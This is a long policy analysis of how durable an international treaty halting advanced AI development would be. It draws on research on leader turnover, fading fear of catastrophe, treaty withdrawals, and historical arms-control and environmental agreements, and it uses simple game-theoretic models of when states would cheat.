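A new leader matters more if the groups that brought that leader to power differ from those that backed the previous one. Researchers at Rice University and the University of California, Berkeley, built a data set to identify such changes. It covers 2,412 leaders in 169 countries between 1919 and 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016).

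In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied bilateral military alliances from 1919 to 2001. When a leader with different supporters took over a non-democratic state, the state was more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date. The same change in a democracy had no effect on the chance of an early end.

Later work extended this to other policies. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) found the same pattern in United Nations votes and economic sanctions. Smith (2016) also found that changes of leader shifted UN voting most in non-democratic states. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) report that changes of leader in autocracies greatly increased the risk of disputes at the World Trade Organization, while changes in democracies did not.

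The evidence on trade is mixed. McGillivray and Smith (2004) found in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* that trade stayed fairly constant in democracies whether or not the leader changed. Leeds and Mattes found that trade policy became more likely to change in both democracies and autocracies when a leader with different supporters took over. The results may differ because many new leaders rely on the same supporters as their predecessors.

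Democracies look less reliable in joint military operations. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) examined 143 troop contributions by 62 states, leaving out the states that led each operation. Nineteen contributors withdrew early. A change of leader raised the likelihood of early withdrawal by about 10% on average, and this effect did not clearly differ between democracies and other states.

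Elections mattered more for democracies. In the fullest version of the statistical model, democracies that held no national election during the operation were much less likely than other states to leave early, but nearly all of that difference disappeared when there was an election. Such detailed comparisons are uncertain because the data include only 19 withdrawals, but they fit cases like Spain's. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won the election of March 2004 after promising to bring Spain's 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq, and withdrew them within two months.

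Pilster and colleagues argue that new leaders withdraw because they may want different things, may judge the same information with more detachment, and have staked less of their own reputation on the policy. All three reasons would apply to a president who inherited an AI halt. A president who had not seen the warnings that produced the treaty, and had never defended it to voters, could abandon it with less embarrassment than the leader who made it.

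Research on alliances is not unanimous either. Pilster and colleagues cite an earlier study by Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who found that regular changes of leader make democracies less reliable allies. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders may prefer limited commitments, which are easier to keep, because they face severe consequences for breaking them. A halt that required a country's most valuable companies to stop their main research would not be a limited commitment, so the good record of democratic alliances may not carry over to it.

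In a 2019 study of 493 international organisations since 1945, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas identified about 200 formal withdrawals. Nationalism did not explain the pattern. States were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences differed from those of other members, when other states had already left, and when the organisation had fewer democratic members. A halt might therefore be vulnerable to a chain of exits, particularly as each departure would also make it more dangerous for the others to stay.

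### Democracies and long-ruling autocrats

An autocrat who expects to rule for decades has more reason to fear a delayed punishment than a leader who expects to leave office soon. In the first table, the longest discovery delay at which a leader still complies is about twice as long for a leader with a 95% yearly chance of staying in office as for one with an 85% chance. Foreign governments also get to know one decision-maker instead of meeting a new one every four or eight years. The advantage shrinks as the autocrat ages, and a ruler who fears a coup may expect less time in office than a popular president.

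The alliance study suggests that autocracies are less predictable when power does change hands. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so new leaders may often depend on much the same groups as the old ones. But the party changed economic course sharply within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. Xi Jinping has led it since 2012 and has no obvious successor, so a treaty signed with him would have to survive a succession that neither side can predict.

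A change of leader can also make cooperation easier. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* finds that rivalries between states are much more likely to end when there is a change in which groups support a leader. A treaty that failed under one pair of leaders might therefore be revived under the next, as long as neither side had achieved a breakout in the meantime.

### The Iran nuclear deal

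In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could cancel it.

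President Trump, who had campaigned against the nuclear deal with Iran, abandoned it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected to the terms themselves, including the dates on which some limits would expire.

The condition for compliance doesn't cover a leader like this, because it assumes that both sides prefer the agreement to its collapse, so that C is larger than R. The threat to end the agreement won't deter a new president who prefers collapse. Better monitoring can't solve this, since such a president has no need to cheat in secret.

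Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then broke them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Joe Biden had become president in January and wanted to restore the deal. If countries punished leaders and forgave their successors, as in McGillivray and Smith's model, cooperation should then have resumed.

Talks broke down in 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again, and American officials said that Biden couldn't give one. Iran had also gained experience with faster centrifuges that no agreement could undo. By 2024 American officials thought it could produce enough material for a bomb within a week or two. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

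Ali Khamenei, an autocrat who had been Iran's supreme leader since 1989, accepted the deal, while the United States, a democracy, withdrew from it. The alliance studies would lead one to expect the opposite, although one case can't overturn an average. The United States tried to return less than three years after leaving, but that was long enough to make the old terms much harder to restore.

### Leaving and rejoining the Paris Agreement

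The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. Obama joined in 2016, again without a Senate vote. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, after a formal absence of 107 days. Trump ordered a second exit on returning to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. In January 2026 he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement rests.

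*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) discusses research suggesting that democracies' policies are steadier than the changes from Obama to Trump to Biden might imply. The Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement are extreme examples, because both divided Democrats and Republicans from the start. President Reagan, by contrast, largely kept to the SALT II limits he had criticised as a candidate. An AI halt would have a better chance of surviving elections if both parties shared the fear behind it.

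After the United States first left the Paris Agreement, no country followed it out or abandoned its own pledges in retaliation. Other countries could wait for the next American election, because a few years of higher emissions do not cancel the benefit of everyone else's cuts. Rivals in an AI halt could not safely wait out a four-year presidential term. At the start of the halt, the follower in Gan's example needs only one year to catch up, and American developers would probably begin at or near the frontier.

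## Changes in how dangerous AI seems

A halt could weaken even if every country kept the same leaders and the technology did not advance. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on how dangerous they think AI is, and their opinions can change while the danger stays the same. In their model, a pause between equal rivals can fail simply because the two governments come to expect less harm from a catastrophe.

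### How a treaty fails as fear fades

Aarne and Petrie's condition for compliance gives a rough idea of when cheating would become worthwhile. Complying is worth 1, and cheating first is worth w × (1 − d) × p, where w is the value of winning, d is the perceived risk of catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If w is 2 and p is 0.6, cheating is worth 1.2 × (1 − d), which is more than 1 once d drops below about 17%. If both governments put the risk at 40% when they sign and their estimate halves every 20 years, cheating becomes worth more than complying after about 25 years.

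The treaty becomes fragile well before that. As long as d is above 17%, the game is a stag hunt, so each state's choice depends on how sure it is that the other will comply. If an open race would be even, a state does better by complying only when it puts the chance of the other complying at 0.2 × (1 − d)/d or more.

| Years since signing | Perceived risk of catastrophe | Value of cheating on a rival that complies | Confidence in the rival needed to comply |
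|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.72 | 30% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.86 | 51% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.96 | 80% |
| 25 | 17% | 1.00 | 99% |

The treaty would survive a crisis in its tenth year that cut each side's confidence in the other from 90% to 60%, but the same crisis in its twentieth year could end it.

Good inspection can compensate for declining fear of AI. If inspectors limited the first defector's chance of winning to 55%, the treaty in this example would last about 43 years, and at 50% it would last however much fear declined. At 70% it would last less than ten years. If the chance started at 60% and rose by half a percentage point a year, as it might if better algorithms left other parties less time to respond to a breach, the treaty would fail in its fourteenth year.

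Winning may also look more valuable as fear fades, because leaders who no longer expect to lose control of superintelligence will think more about the wealth and cures it could bring. If w rose from 2 to 2.2, compliance would fail once perceived risk fell to 24%, rather than 17%.

The treaty lasts only while both governments remain afraid of a race. If each American presidential term brought a 5% chance of an administration that estimated the risk of catastrophe at below 17%, the chance of at least one such administration in twelve terms would be 46%. That administration might cheat even if it still thought a race had about a 14% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the treaty could break down long before either government thought the danger had passed.

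### What makes fear fade

A successful halt prevents the disasters that would remind people why they need it. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that the experts' warnings are right. If they are right, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and existing AI will cause a serious accident in about one year in twenty. If they are wrong, a race is safe, and such accidents happen in one year in a hundred. The official initially puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 40%, but should lower that estimate to 21% after 25 years without an accident, and to 16% after 33 years.

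This official has reasoned correctly from the evidence, but the assumption about accidents may be wrong. If only systems more capable than the treaty allows would cause serious accidents, the years without accidents are not evidence about the danger, because the treaty prevented the accidents. The estimate should stay at 40%. Voters and politicians may not distinguish this case from the one the official assumed, particularly when they use the permitted AI every day and find it harmless.

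Twenty-five years after a treaty is signed, voters under 40 would have been under 15 at the signing. Vaccination is a rough analogy, since parents who have never seen a child with measles can find it easier to refuse the vaccine. People can still learn about the danger of nuclear weapons from photographs and survivors' accounts of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but after a successful AI halt, later generations would have only forecasts and arguments about a disaster that never happened.

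Progress on safety also reduces fear, and this is justified when the progress is real. In Gan's model, both countries continue safety research while they pause. The modelled risk of catastrophe is 80% if they race immediately, 27% if they resume development after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months, 2.3% after 36 months and 1.5% after 48 months. The fourth year lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, so a government that believed these figures would see little reason to extend the pause.

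But the figures hold only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. If the second project also finishes, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%. Two governments could therefore agree on all the safety research but disagree about whether the pause had reduced the risk enough, and the more optimistic one would want to restart sooner.

Fear can also fade on only one side. A government whose scientists made secret progress on safety might trust them to build superintelligence safely and still think its rival would fail. Tan's saviour premium, a state's extra reason to go first when it thinks its own engineers are more careful, would then grow as safety research advanced.

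### What renews it

In the example, one serious accident in the tenth year would raise the official's estimate of the risk of a race from 33% to 62%. It would then take more than 60 years without another serious accident for the estimate to fall below 17%. Occasional accidents could therefore make a treaty last much longer, provided people took them as warnings about superintelligence. But people might blame the company that made the system, and ask for better products rather than a longer halt.

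An accident in a rival's secret project would show that the technology was dangerous, but also that the rival had been cheating, and other governments might respond by restarting their own programmes.

Expert warnings have already had some effect. Roussel and colleagues trace a rise in concern from March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and several governments then set up institutes to study AI safety.

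Political concern can fall again quickly. Roussel and colleagues also count President Biden's October 2023 order as a sign of this concern. It required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the same research, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

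Warnings might also carry less weight during a long halt. Fewer people would work on advanced AI, and many of those who still understood it would be inspectors or safety researchers whose jobs depended on the treaty. Opponents could dismiss their warnings as self-interested. Researchers could still demonstrate dangerous behaviour in the models the treaty allows, but those demonstrations would become familiar and could not show what a superintelligence would do.

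### How afraid people are now

Surveys find widespread concern, at least in the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from April 2023, in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

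These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether fear is rising. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for the policy it asked about. None of the polls covers China, whose government would have to be just as committed to a halt. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction while thinking it very unlikely, and can agree that superintelligence should be delayed until it is safe without being willing to give up much for the delay.

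Researchers' estimates are easier to compare with the condition for compliance. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. In a survey Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, experts put the chance that the outcome of advanced AI would be bad or extremely bad at 31%. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, so the two results don't show that experts have become less worried.

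If winning is worth 2 and the first defector's chance of winning, p, is 0.6, a government that accepted the median researcher's risk estimate of 5% would value cheating at 1.14. Keeping the treaty is worth 1, so the government would break it. Cheating would still be worth 1.02 at a risk of 15%, which Roussel and colleagues assume for a state that races and wins. At a perceived risk of 5%, the treaty would hold only if inspectors kept the first defector's chance of winning below 53%.

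The survey asked about AI in general, and an uncontrolled race might well be more dangerous. But unless inspection was excellent, this treaty would hold only if leaders were much more frightened than the typical researcher was in 2023. If an accident or sudden warning had frightened them into signing, their estimates of the danger might later fall back towards the researchers', and the treaty would lose much of its support.

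### When fear is too strong

More fear does not always make a treaty safer, because a government that is frightened enough may be unwilling to retaliate. In Gan's main example, governments think a race has a 40% risk of catastrophe. Gan also runs the model with the risks from the scenario it is based on, which are 2.3% if both countries pause for the full 36 months and 80% if they race from the start.

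With an 80% risk, the threat to restart is not credible. Gan values survival at 1 and half of the control over advanced AI at 2, and subtracts 0.8 for development and 0.2 for pausing. A race is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. A country that stays paused while its rival advances loses its share of control, but it gets at least 0.2 × 1 − 0.2, or 0, because one project is no riskier than two. A leader that caught the follower cheating would therefore do better to stay paused. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it.

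As safety research continues during the pause, a race becomes easier to survive. After 6.1 months, restarting is better than waiting, so the threat to restart becomes credible. Cooperation is then worthwhile until month 10.4, after which the burden of deterring a breach outweighs the treaty's benefits.

The problem is the opposite in Gan's low-risk run, where full-speed development by the leader alone has a 25% risk and a race between the two countries has a 28% risk. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a race is worth 1.36 to each country, and even a treaty that removed all the risk would be worth only 1.44 more. Neither country will therefore pay for enough inspection, and cooperation ends almost at once.

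| Perceived risk of catastrophe in an immediate race | When cooperation is worthwhile | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | months 6.1 to 10.4 | At first, neither side would answer a breach |
| 40% (main example) | start to month 18.9 | The time to answer a breach shrinks |
| 28% | start to month 0.1 | The treaty is worth too little to pay for inspection |

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the low-risk case to month 5.3. The dates depend on Gan's assumed payoffs. The table does not isolate the effect of fear of a race, because the risks of pausing and of cheating alone also differ between the rows.

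High fear is a problem in this model only if a government still wants to cheat. In the high-risk run, complying is worth about 2.7. By Gan's formula, a lone breakout is worth more than that only if the government attempting it puts its own risk of catastrophe below about 29%. If a government thought any attempt to build superintelligence would probably kill everyone, it would not want to cheat, and its rival would not need to threaten it.

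A restraint treaty is in danger when one government expects a race to be fatal and the other trusts its own engineers to prevent disaster. The frightened government won't restart its programme in response to a breach, so the confident one can cheat without fear of a race. Sanctions and sabotage would be better threats than restarting, since the frightened government could carry them out without starting a second dangerous project. Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief between governments for future work, but expect them to affect whether a pause is rational.

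### Fear of a rival

Fear of a rival can give a state a reason to leave the treaty, even though its fear of AI is a reason to stay. When a government is at war or thinks war is likely, it values peace under the treaty less, so the relative value of winning rises. If w rose from 2 to 3 in the earlier example, cheating would be worth 1.08 with the perceived risk of catastrophe still at 40%, and the treaty could fail in its first year.

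A state that fears its rival would win an open race has good reason to avoid one. The treaty is in more danger when a state fears that its rival is already cheating or is about to attack.

The United States started the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project went on, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that superintelligence is different because it would endanger its developer as well as the enemy. That should make leaders more cautious, but only if they believe in the danger. One commenter on the essay thought that the rivalry with China was mostly an American idea, and that China was more interested in cheap models and industrial uses. If so, the United States could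 break a treaty out of fear of a Chinese project that did not exist.

Five European countries have recently left the Ottawa Treaty because they had become more afraid of Russia. The 1997 treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. Russia, China and the United States never joined, but Russia's western neighbours gradually did (Delval and Rogers, 2026). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made them reconsider.

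| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The United Nations circulated the five notices of withdrawal in 2025 as *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*. Estonia wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action" now that the security situation was worse. Latvia wrote that the region had changed fundamentally in the 20 years since Latvia joined the treaty, and that nothing could replace mines in its defences. Lithuania pointed out that Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, although Ukraine belonged to the treaty. Finland wanted to be ready for a long, large-scale war. Poland feared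 that an enemy would exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

None of the five argued that landmines had become less harmful. Lithuania reaffirmed its support for the treaty's humanitarian aims, and Estonia acknowledged that they still mattered. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, most of them civilians, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The original reason for the ban had not weakened, but these governments thought they now had a stronger reason to leave.

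When Lithuania left the ban on cluster munitions, it said in its withdrawal notice, published in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), that it had signed early to set an example for the region and had hoped the other states would follow. A government that joined an AI halt early, hoping that a dangerous neighbour would join later, could come to regret it too.

Ukraine could not leave so easily, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the fighting ends. Instead, it announced that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025 (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025). The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). The withdrawal rule kept Ukraine formally bound but did not make it accept the ban while it was fighting for survival.

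The five exits from the landmine treaty were the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to Abramson, but 162 members remained in December 2026. Landmines are a weak guide to AI in one respect, because a single superintelligence might make other countries' restraint pointless, while Poland's mines do not have that effect on Brazil's. The five countries also left openly, with six months' notice. In Gan's example, a follower that began work on the day it gave such notice would have partly caught up with the leader before its withdrawal took effect.

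The threat also came from a country outside the mine ban. A halt that bound both the United States and China would avoid that problem between them, as long as each trusted the inspections. But if a third country could build advanced AI and stayed out of the treaty, its neighbours would face the asymmetry that Poland complained of, and a war could persuade them to leave even if they still feared superintelligence as much as when they signed.

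## How long comparable treaties have lasted

New leaders, fading fear and war each raise the chance that a treaty collapses in a given year. Small differences in that yearly chance add up to large differences in the chance that the treaty survives several decades.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 78% | 61% |
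| 1% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 55% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 21% | 8% | 0.6% |

A treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year will probably collapse within 35 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, it needs a yearly chance of collapse of about 0.2%.

Nobody could confirm from experience that a new kind of treaty had a yearly risk of collapse of 0.2% or less. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 combined years of similar treaties without a collapse.

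Old treaties can also make new ones look safer than they are. Suppose half of all treaties have a 0.5% risk of failing each year and the other half have a 5% risk. After 50 years, 43% survive, and nine in ten of the survivors are from the safer half. The average yearly risk among treaties still in force has fallen from 2.75% to 0.9%, although no individual treaty has become safer.

### What the large samples show

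Between 1815 and 2005, states founded 561 intergovernmental organisations with at least three member states, a permanent office and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, but this figure excludes the organisations that still existed. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

Cooperation sometimes continued after an organisation ended. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. States formally dissolved 58, and 48 gradually became inactive.

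The deaths cluster in periods of upheaval. About 5% of existing organisations died in the 1980s, 18% in the 1990s and 29% in the 1940s, equivalent to yearly risks of about 0.5%, 2% and 3.4%. A treaty that faced forty years like the 1980s and one decade like the 1940s would have a 58% chance of surviving all fifty years, with more risk from that one decade than from the other forty years combined.

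Organisations with worldwide membership die less often than regional ones, which is encouraging for a halt that nearly every country joined. But security organisations seem to die more often than other kinds, and states tend not to replace them. Size and importance probably help an organisation survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and that only 21 major organisations have died since 1815.

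Many organisations survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that had promised free trade among their members. About 52% were working and 10% were dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which still met although their members traded less with each other than their size and location would predict.

Gray links survival to whether an organisation can attract good staff and let them act independently. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM struggled to fill senior posts as Georgetown, Guyana, where it has its headquarters, became poorer and more violent. An AI inspectorate would find recruitment harder still, since after a few decades hardly anyone would have built advanced AI legally. Gray has since suggested comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with those of earlier years to see whether it is declining, and governments could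 monitor an inspectorate in the same way.

Treaties seldom lose members. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5%) had lost a member this way. The share was 14% for treaties concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, which had been in force longest. These figures overstate discontent, because some governments were leaving obsolete agreements or replacing an old treaty with a revised one.

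The pattern is similar for international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. By some calculations, governments carried out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In an article for Good Authority, the same researchers write that the withdrawals affected only 17% of organisations. They find that countries losing power are more likely to leave, and that chains of exits are unusual. But a founding member's departure raises the risk that the organisation will die, and the founders of an AI halt would be the United States and China.

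About half of the countries that left an organisation later returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s and rejoined in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. Unlike UNESCO and the Paris Agreement, an AI halt could not safely wait for an important member to change its mind.

### Legal survival and compliance

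Helfer criticises scholars for treating exit and breach as the same thing. A state that cheats can keep its vote and its seat at meetings, which a state that exits gives up. In a database of exits, the cheating state is indistinguishable from a member that complies.

A treaty's lifespan is a poor measure of its success. Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), examined 29 arms control agreements that had entered into force, and counted an agreement as surviving even if members accused each other of breaking it. Agreements lasting more than 24 years tended to include a nuclear power, and some had no provisions for verification. The sample is small, and several agreements were too young to count as long-lived. But agreements without inspectors might last because nobody finds the violations that would cause a crisis.

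Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which draws on 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, found that treaties requiring the approval of two-thirds of the Senate lasted longer than comparable agreements requiring only a simple majority in each house. Senate approval may strengthen a commitment, but presidents may also use the harder procedure for agreements that already have firm support.

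### Five treaties and what their members gave up

The following treaties have all survived for decades, and most have survived serious violations or the loss of an important member.

| Treaty | In effect since | What it prohibits | Main breach or exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961 | Military activity and new territorial claims in Antarctica | No major breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Secret Soviet programme |
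| Whaling moratorium | 1986 | Commercial whaling | Japan left in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | Making most chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Illegal production in China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Syrian attacks |

Most members gave up things they could do without. The United States still had its nuclear arsenal when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and when it agreed to destroy its ageing chemical weapons. Manufacturers were developing substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. Nobody had found much of military or commercial value in Antarctica, and the treaty froze the seven countries' territorial claims there without requiring them to renounce them.

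Whaling had been a large industry, but it was shrinking. Japan ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and only a few thousand by the time it left the International Whaling Commission, which runs the moratorium on commercial whaling.

The Soviet Union treated biological weapons as worth keeping and expanded its programme around the time the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. It did so partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

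### How others found the cheating

Western governments had clues about the Soviet programme long before they understood it. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other members no right to inspect the site. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

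An AI treaty would need much faster detection. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of a halt catches up in 12 months. If monitors took 14 years on average to discover a secret project, they would have only about a 7% chance of finding it within those 12 months. Even the low standard of deterrence in Gan's model requires a 32% chance.

Scientists found the illegal CFCs by measuring the air. They knew how fast the concentration of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, should be falling. After 2012 it fell more slowly than that, and in 2018 they reported that somebody was probably making the gas again. A year later, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the additional emissions to eastern China.

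Finding the breach took about six years, even though the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and cannot be hidden. If detection takes six years on average, the chance of finding a breach within 12 months is about 15%. A secret AI project would release no gas that gave it away, although a large one would use a conspicuous amount of electricity.

In Syria, the violations were obvious but the government denied them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American military action, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Inspectors then oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syrian forces later used chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. An international investigation blamed the Syrian government six months later, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the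 investigators' mandate.

Inspectors missed parts of Syria's chemical weapons programme even though they had access to the country. Syria declared 27 sites connected to the programme, but after President Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors said there might be more than 100. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous access to known data centres, but Syria's case suggests that undeclared sites would be the harder problem.

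Japan left the International Whaling Commission openly, so other members did not need to investigate to detect its departure. For decades, Japan had hunted whales in the Antarctic under an exception for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its programme there did not qualify. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018, left in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month.

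The Soviet Union killed about 180,000 more whales than it reported, mostly between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, when the International Whaling Commission set quotas instead of banning commercial whaling. The full extent emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed and its former whaling scientists published the real figures.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty can inspect each other's stations at any time, and their inspections have found no serious military violation. Open access makes cheating harder, but members have also had little to gain from cheating. Britain and Argentina remained members even while they fought in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area.

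### What happened after a breach

All five agreements are still in effect, but the responses to violations were uneven.

The Soviet Union suffered no formal penalty under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the other members stayed. They spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The convention still has no inspectorate, and the United States still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

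The Montreal Protocol had the most successful response to a violation. China closed illegal factories and tightened its inspections, and by 2019 most of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had stopped. Private companies had been breaking Chinese law because CFC-11 was cheap, and the government had not been seeking an advantage over its rivals. Enforcing the treaty therefore did not require China to give up a national project.

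Syria did not fully cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States launched missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 and struck Syria again in 2018 with Britain and France. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. These measures may have deterred some chemical attacks, but they did not make the government reveal all the chemical weapons it had kept.

Japan's exit had little effect on the moratorium. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and moved its whaling to its own waters. Norway had already objected to the moratorium, so it could legally continue commercial whaling, and Iceland resumed after rejoining the commission with a reservation. Most other countries had no whaling industry left and nothing to gain by following these three.

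### When one breach is enough

Treaties can last much longer if they can survive cheating. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year and survives nine in ten such breaches. Its yearly chance of collapse is then 0.2%, so it has a 90% chance of lasting 50 years. If every serious breach ended the treaty, that chance would be only 36%.

The five treaties have been in effect for a combined total of about 225 years, and four of them had a major breach or exit, a rate of about 1.8% a year for each treaty. The count is crude because it includes only one event per treaty and treats Japan's lawful exit as equal to a weapons programme. At that rate, a treaty that would end after one such event would have about a 40% chance of lasting 50 years.

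An AI halt would probably fall between these extremes. Inspectors might stop a project that had obtained a few hundred illegal chips, and the halt could continue. But to match the treaty that survives nine in ten serious breaches, the coalition would have to stop nine in ten serious AI projects before they succeeded. None of the five cases shows that governments can do this, because cheating in those cases gave no one a decisive advantage and slow responses were often good enough.

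Members of an AI restraint treaty would also be more tempted to cheat. The Washington and London naval treaties and the main treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals covered weapons that their members still valued, and none lasted much longer than thirty years. The mine ban treaty lost five members when a threat from Russia made landmines seem useful again. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty has lasted longer, but it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

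Superintelligence could be worth far more to a government than whaling or chemical weapons, which makes the comparison with past treaties discouraging. It is less discouraging if leaders come to see superintelligence as a weapon that would kill its owner, because they would then be giving up something they did not want, as Nixon was when he renounced biological weapons. But the Soviet Union decided that biological weapons were worth having.

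### What the record leaves out

None of the five agreements has collapsed, but that is only weak evidence that a new treaty would last. Even if all treaties carried the same risk, 225 years without a collapse would be compatible at the 95% level with a yearly risk as high as 1.3%. A treaty with that risk has only about a 51% chance of lasting 50 years. The five are also a favourable sample, because treaties that fail early are less likely to become famous examples.

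Budlong used a list of 48 arms control agreements proposed since 1945, 19 of which had never entered into force. Figures for how long treaties last usually leave out such failures. Gray also cites researchers who argue that states join organisations whose rules require little beyond what they would have done anyway. If so, states' good record of complying with those rules is weak evidence of how they would comply with a treaty as demanding as an AI halt.

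The record also leaves out any violations that remain secret. The world learned the extent of the Soviet Union's illegal whaling and its germ weapons program largely because scientists defected or the Soviet state fell apart. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, both agreements might look more successful today. Governments that never collapsed may have hidden other violations.

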